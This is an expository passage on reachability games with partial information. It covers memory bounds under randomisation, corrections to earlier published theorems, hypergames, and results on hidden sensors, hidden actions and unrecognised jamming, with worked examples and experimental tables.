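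The memory bounds for pure strategies therefore carry over. In the example with states 1 and 2, he has to play $a,a,b,b$ and so on, and he can't work out from his belief alone which pair comes next. Even if he saw everything in the old game, he sees only part of the new one, because its state includes his first action, which he can't see. This is why the tower appears in the last column of the table at the start of this section.

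Randomising also makes his own belief less precise. If $A$ is the set of actions that his device might have picked, his belief changes from $B$ to

$$B' = \Big(\bigcup_{a \in A} \mathrm{Post}_a(B)\Big) \cap \gamma .$$

If he saw the action, only one of the sets in this union would count.

We can also translate in the other direction. Almost-sure winning depends only on which actions he might play, not on their exact probabilities. So in each round he can choose a set of actions without randomizing, and the device draws one uniformly from it. A game with 5 actions becomes a game with 31, one for each nonempty set. Any method that finds pure strategies can therefore also solve games in which he can't see his own actions.

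### The claims this corrected

These results contradict two earlier claims. In 2007, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues remarked, without proof, that their results for a reacher who sees his own actions extend easily to a reacher who does not, if the avoider sees everything. In 2009, Gripon and Serre published a theorem that belief-based strategies are enough for a reacher who does not see his own actions, even when both players see only part of the game. They concluded that an algorithm could try all these strategies in doubly exponential time.

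The first mistake had limited consequences. Belief-based strategies are not enough, but strategies with exponential memory are, and the problem is still EXPTIME-complete. The second was much more serious, because winning can require memory at least as large as a tower of exponentials, rather than a single exponential.

The later version of the paper, used in the previous section, restricts the theorem to players who see their own actions. Gripon and Serre say there that their constructions for the other case were wrong, and refer readers to Chatterjee and Doyen for the solution.

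Carayol and colleagues avoid the difficulty by studying only pure strategies, with which it makes no difference whether players see their own actions.

### Which player is better informed

When both players see only part of the game, pure strategies are easier to find if the avoider is better informed than the reacher, meaning that she can tell apart any two states that he can. Carayol and colleagues then replace each state with the avoider's belief, which she can always compute because she knows everything he observes and can work out his actions from his pure strategy. She sees everything in the new game, so the earlier method applies, but the game may be exponentially larger, which makes the total time doubly exponential.

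Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Games with a Weak Adversary*, reach the same bound by replacing chance with a third player, who sees everything and helps the reacher. Once the reacher and the avoider have fixed pure strategies, the helper can steer the token to the target exactly when chance would have taken it there with positive probability. For pure strategies, the results are:

| Who sees more | Memory the reacher may need | Deciding whether he can win |
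|---|---|---|
| Avoider sees everything | exponential | EXPTIME-complete |
| Avoider sees only part, but more than he does | at most doubly exponential | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Reacher sees everything | tower | decidable in tower time |
| Neither is better informed | finite, but at least a tower | left open by Carayol and colleagues |

If the reacher sees nothing and the avoider is better informed, exponential space is enough to decide whether the reacher has a pure strategy that wins with positive probability. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that some games require exponential space even if the avoider also sees nothing.

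If the reacher can randomise and sees his own actions, the first two rows no longer differ, and deciding whether he wins almost surely is EXPTIME-complete in both.

In the last row, knowing that finite memory is enough does not by itself give an algorithm. A computer can try every strategy with one memory state, then every strategy with two, and so on, and will eventually find a winning one if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, because there is no known bound on the memory at which it could stop.

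## Hidden sensors and hidden actions

In the games so far, both players know the rules, including what the other can see and do. A defender may prefer to install a sensor without telling the attacker.

An almost-surely winning strategy must succeed against every reply, including the one a fully informed opponent would choose. Secrecy can therefore help the reacher only if it keeps the avoider from using some of her replies. A hidden sensor does this because she can't jam a sensor she hasn't found. Hiding an action keeps her from knowing which of her own moves are dangerous, but this is a weaker guarantee because she may choose a safe move anyway.

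### Hypergames

In 1977 Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames* to describe conflicts in which the players misunderstand the situation or each other. A hypergame consists of one game for each player, and each player reasons as if their own game were the real one. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis illustrate this in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't realise that scissors is allowed. In her game, paper beats rock and ties with paper, so she can't lose by playing it. Her opponent knows all three actions, plays scissors and wins. Hypergame theorists call this a strategic surprise. Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed the fall of France in 1940 in a similar way.

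In a level-1 hypergame, the players see different games but don't know it. At level 2, at least one player knows that the other may see a different game, and can work out what the other will do in it. Level 3 adds beliefs about those beliefs. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3 because people seldom reason any deeper. A hidden sensor leads to a level-2 hypergame, in which the defender knows both games and the attacker knows only her own.

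To predict what a mistaken player will do, the defender needs to define rational play in the game that player believes she is playing. *Deceptive Labeling* (2020) calls a strategy *subjectively rationalizable* if, in the player's view of the game, it is a best response to some strategy that is itself a best response for the opponent. In the paper's example, an attacker mistakes a honeypot, a decoy computer, for an ordinary one. She has a move that wins the real game, but she may choose another that wins only in the game she believes she is playing.

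Game theorists more often model ignorance with Bayesian games, in which the players share a list of possibilities and assign probabilities to them. Bayesian games don't suit an attacker who has never thought about what sensors the defender might be hiding, because she has no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

### A game with a hidden sensor

The 2024 model by Udupa and colleagues is the sensor-jamming game from earlier sections, with one sensor hidden. The defender is the reacher and the attacker is the avoider. One round goes like this:

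- The defender chooses a move and a set of sensors to query.
- The token moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and his move.
- The attacker sees the new state and his query, and jams some of the sensors she knows about.
- Each sensor that he queried and she didn't jam tells him whether the token is in the area it covers.

In their 2022 paper on the game without hidden sensors, Udupa and colleagues prove that the defender's belief always contains the true state. The proof depends on the fact that jamming can remove a reading but can't produce a false one. If the attacker could forge readings, the defender might rule out the true state.

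The attacker learns about the hidden sensor when the defender first queries it. She then needs time to respond, perhaps to install a jammer near it. If the delay is $\tau$, she can't jam the sensor for $\tau$ rounds, counting the round of that first query, whether or not he queries it again. If $\tau = 0$, she can jam it in that first round.

In the five-state example, the defender starts in $s_1$, and either of his two moves takes the token to $s_2$ or $s_3$ at random. From $s_2$ only move $b$ leads to the goal, from $s_3$ only move $a$ does, and the wrong move leads to a dead end. He can query any two of four sensors, and she can jam any one:

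| Sensor | Covers $s_2$ | Covers $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B (hidden) | no | yes |
| C | no | no |
| D | yes | yes |

In the door game with sensors, only sensor B tells the two doors apart. If the attacker knows about B and can jam it, she jams it whenever her opponent queries it, and he has to guess. If B is hidden and the delay is 1, he queries A and B in the first round, and she can jam A but not B. Although B works only once, that one reading shows him where the token is, and he then makes the right move.

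### Which starts can change

As shown earlier, better signals for the reacher can only turn a start where both players have a chance into one that he wins almost surely. The same is true of a hidden sensor. It can't help where the attacker wins almost surely, because no path leads from there to the goal, whatever the sensor shows. Where the defender wins almost surely without the sensor, he still does with it, because he can leave it off.

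Before he uses the hidden sensor, the defender could also reveal to the attacker that her picture of the game is wrong, by making a move that makes no sense in it. Udupa and colleagues prove that he never has a reason to make such a move. From a start where both players have a chance, a move that uses only known sensors looks irrational to her only if it is certain to lead to a state that she wins, and the hidden sensor couldn't help him there. So he can make moves that look normal to her until the round in which he queries the hidden sensor.

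### Solving the game backwards

Udupa and colleagues split the game at the defender's first query to the sensor and solve the later part first. In this part, which they call the delay-attack game, the attacker knows about the sensor and the countdown is running. A position consists of the token's state, the defender's belief and the number of rounds counted so far. Both players know the rules, so the two nested loops described earlier find the positions that he wins almost surely.

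In the initial game, the attacker doesn't yet know about the sensor. The defender wins if he reaches a position from which he can win without the sensor, or if he queries the sensor when he wins the delay-attack game from every position that might follow. The calculation counts a query at any other time as a loss. Running the same two loops on this game gives his *deceptive winning region*, and his strategy there includes when to query the sensor.

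In the five-state example with a delay of 1, he wins the delay-attack game as soon as he queries A and B on leaving $s_1$, so the initial game from $s_1$ takes one round.

### Does the attacker have to be rational?

The method assumes that the attacker uses only jams that are rational in the game as she sees it. Its guarantee doesn't need this assumption, which matters because guarantees that depend on how an opponent reasons are often fragile.

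Before the sensor comes into use, the assumption excludes only jams that lead to positions the defender can win without it. If the attacker makes such a jam anyway, he wins from there. Once she knows about the sensor, the assumption excludes only jams that lead to positions he wins in the delay-attack game, so these can't hurt him either. He would win from the same starts if she could choose any jam, as long as she couldn't jam the hidden sensor before the countdown ended.

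Udupa and colleagues prove a related result. If a strategy beats an attacker who might use any rational jam, it also beats one who uses only some of those jams.

The defender would win from exactly the same starts if the attacker had known about the sensor all along but still couldn't jam it until $\tau$ rounds after its first use. Her delay in jamming therefore matters more than her ignorance. In practice, secrecy is useful because it keeps her from starting on a jammer until he first uses the sensor. If he had announced it in advance, she could have had a jammer ready. A hidden sensor is useless when the delay is 0, because she has no need to jam it before he first queries it and can jam it from then on.

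The guarantee depends on her being able to jam only the sensors she knows about. A jammer that blocked every signal in an area would also block a hidden sensor there, even if she never learned that it existed. The defender must also know the delay. If he overestimates it, he may query the sensor too early and find it jammed when he needs it again.

### Two experiments

Udupa and colleagues tested the method on two simulated games. The first is played on a network of 25 nodes with two goal nodes and three dead ends. The defender can query any three of five sensors, the attacker can jam any one, and one sensor is hidden.

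The second is a 6-by-6 grid based on the video game Mario Bros. Mario has to reach the Princess without running into a bomb or a piranha plant, and he sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. King Koopa can jam one sensor at a time. Two of the four sensors are hidden, and using either one reveals both.

They compared how many starting positions the defender wins from almost surely when the attacker knows all the sensors and when some are hidden. They define a game's *value of deception* as the share of starting positions, among those where both players have a chance, that hiding the sensors turns into almost-sure wins for the defender. The running time is the total for building and solving all the games.

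| | No hidden sensor | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network:** winning starts | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Value of deception | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Running time (seconds) | | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| **Grid:** winning starts | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Value of deception | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.315 | 0.421 |
| Running time (seconds) | | 421 | 479 | 805 | 1,192 |

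In the network, three new starts give a value of 0.25, so both players had a chance from 12 starts. Of the other 13, the defender already won from nine and the attacker wins from four, the three dead ends and node 17. Hiding a sensor does not let the defender win from any of these four, whatever the delay.

One protected reading helps the defender at node 5, where a move takes the token to node 4 or node 10 and no single next move is safe from both. The four known sensors cannot distinguish these nodes, because two cover both and two cover neither, but the hidden sensor covers only node 4. With a delay of at least 1, the defender queries the hidden sensor on leaving node 5 and knows which way to go. A second protected round adds no starting nodes, but a third adds nodes 0, 1 and 7.

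In the grid, a second round of delay helps because Mario may need the hidden sensor twice. If he moves right from cell 15, he may land in cell 10 or cell 16, which require different moves, and only a hidden sensor tells them apart. One protected reading is therefore enough from cell 15. From cell 21, he needs the sensor to find out where he has landed, and if he is in cell 15, he needs it again in the next round. Koopa can jam it by then with a delay of 1 but not with a delay of 2, so the longer delay makes cell 21 a winning start.

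A longer delay only takes jams away from the attacker, so the defender's region can't shrink as the delay grows. The running time grows, mainly because each extra round of delay adds another set of positions to the delay-attack game. In the grid, building that game took 75 seconds with a delay of 0 and 483 seconds with a delay of 3. Udupa and colleagues report that the initial game gets quicker to build as the delay grows, because the defender has already won more of its positions. Their timings show this only from a delay of 1 onwards. Building the initial game took 45 seconds with a delay of 0, then 78, 53 and 35 seconds with delays of 1, 2 and 3.

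Both games are small, and in both the attacker can jam only one sensor at a time. The experiments show that hiding a sensor can add many winning starting states in some games, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a real sensor network.

### Hidden actions

A hidden action can make a difference from starting states where a hidden sensor can't. Kulkarni and Fu's *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021) studies turn-based games without chance in which both players see the state. The reacher has some actions that the avoider doesn't know about. Whenever he uses one, she sees it and updates her beliefs about what he can do, which may include actions she hasn't seen. If he jumps five stairs at once, for example, she can conclude that he could also jump three or four.

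Their four-state example has a target $s_0$. In $s_2$ the avoider chooses between $b_1$, which leads to $s_1$, and $b_2$, which leads to $s_3$. From $s_3$ the token returns to $s_2$ whatever the reacher does. From $s_1$ he can reach the target, but only with the action $a_1$. She believes that his only action is $a_2$. The winning regions are:

| | Reacher wins from | Avoider wins from |
|---|---|---|
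| He doesn't have $a_1$ | $s_0$ | $s_1, s_2, s_3$ |
| He has $a_1$ and she knows | $s_0, s_1$ | $s_2, s_3$ |
| He has $a_1$, she doesn't know, and she sometimes plays every move that looks safe | $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$ | none |

The new action changes both regions even if she knows about it, because it creates a new play from $s_1$ to the target. Kulkarni and Fu prove that giving the reacher more actions can only enlarge his region and shrink hers, as in the earlier argument about extra actions.

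Hiding the action also adds $s_2$ and $s_3$ to his winning states. In the real game, she is safe in $s_2$ as long as she always plays $b_2$. But she thinks the target is out of reach, so $b_1$ looks just as safe to her. He plays $a_2$ in $s_3$ and waits. If she picks between the two moves with a fair coin, the chance that she hasn't played $b_1$ after ten visits to $s_2$ is 1 in 1,024. Once she plays it, he uses $a_1$ and wins. He must not use $a_1$ in $s_3$, where it gains nothing, because she would learn that he has it and play $b_2$ from then on.

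Deception does not help him win surely. In any state where she can win the real game, she has a move that keeps her safe. That move also looks safe to her, because she knows only some of his actions and a move that is safe against all of them is safe against those. So there is always a play in which she happens to choose a safe move every time, and he does not win.

The almost-sure win therefore depends on Kulkarni and Fu's explicit assumption that the avoider plays every move that looks safe to her with positive probability. She is indifferent between $b_1$ and $b_2$, so she might well do this. But if she always plays $b_2$, she stays safe forever. She still has this surely winning strategy, but because she doesn't know about the hidden action, she has no reason to prefer it. In the sensor game, by contrast, the defender's guarantee holds whatever she prefers.

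Kulkarni and Fu tested the method on a game of capture the flag on a 5-by-5 grid. The reacher wants to capture two flags in the avoider's territory. The avoider can't leave her territory and doesn't know that the reacher can jump over walls and cut through fences. Once he has cut a fence, she can pass through it too. If she sees him jump in one direction, she knows that he can jump in all four. In a second version, he must capture the flags in a fixed order and avoid colliding with her.

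| | Flags in any order | Fixed order, no collisions |
|---|---|---|
| States in the game | 6,388 | 4,880 |
| He wins if she knows his actions | 6,133 | 4,724 |
| He wins surely by deception | 6,133 | 4,724 |
| He wins almost surely by deception | 6,370 | 4,868 |
| Value of deception | 0.929 | 0.923 |

These values are not directly comparable with the far lower ones for hidden sensors, because the two papers measure different things. Kulkarni and Fu divide the number of states gained through deception by the number that the avoider wins when she knows his actions. In the first version, deception gains 237 of these 255 states. In the sensor game, this ratio would always be 0, because a hidden sensor never gains a state that the attacker wins.

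Secrecy can also help a player who wants only a better chance of winning. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study hidden actions in stochastic games where the players act simultaneously. They measure the value of a hidden action by how much more the reacher gets than in the game where his opponent knows everything. Their method maximises a lower bound on this value, because his opponent may notice during play that something is wrong and change her strategy in ways he can't predict. They tested it on a soccer-inspired robot motion problem.

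### Mistaking an attack for bad luck

The reacher can also be the one who misunderstands the game. In *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021) consider a robot that queries sensors over a wireless network and assumes that missing readings are random failures, when in fact an attacker who knows what the robot believes is jamming the sensors. Kulkarni and colleagues ask from which states the attacker can ensure that the robot fails even though it calculates that it will succeed with probability 1. They call this the cost of unawareness.

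Planning for random failures does make the robot more careful. In a six-state example, it may land in $s_1$ or $s_2$, which require different actions, or stay in its starting state $s_0$. It can query sensors 0 and 1 or sensors 0 and 2:

| Sensor | States covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | $s_0, s_1$ |
| 1 | $s_1, s_2$ |
| 2 | $s_0, s_2, s_3$ |

If no sensor ever fails, querying sensors 0 and 1 is enough. But if sensor 0 fails, sensor 1 can't distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$, so the robot queries sensors 0 and 2 instead. If either of these fails, the other can still rule out $s_1$ or $s_2$.

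This kind of care isn't enough against an attacker, because she can make the same sensor fail every time. In a four-state example, the robot can be in $s_0$ or $s_1$, and one sensor would tell it which. The robot repeats the same move and query until that sensor works, which would eventually happen if the sensor failed at random. But the attacker jams it in every round, so the robot's belief never becomes precise enough to leave the two states, and it never reaches the goal.

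This doesn't contradict the theorem about the attacker's almost-sure region, because she wins with probability 1 only against the strategy the robot has chosen. Since the robot expects to reach the goal, some path must lead there, and jamming can't block it. So if the robot moved at random, it would reach the goal with positive probability whatever she jammed. It loses that chance because it waits for a reading that never comes.

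The robot could notice that something is wrong. If it expects each reading to fail independently one time in ten, 20 failures in a row have a probability of $10^{-20}$. For a more precise test, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest inferring the rule behind the observed failures and comparing it with the attacker's best strategy. In the 2022 model by Udupa and colleagues, the defender knows from the outset that missing readings are attacks. He can therefore choose his queries with the attacker's best reply in mind and rely on the winning region he computes.
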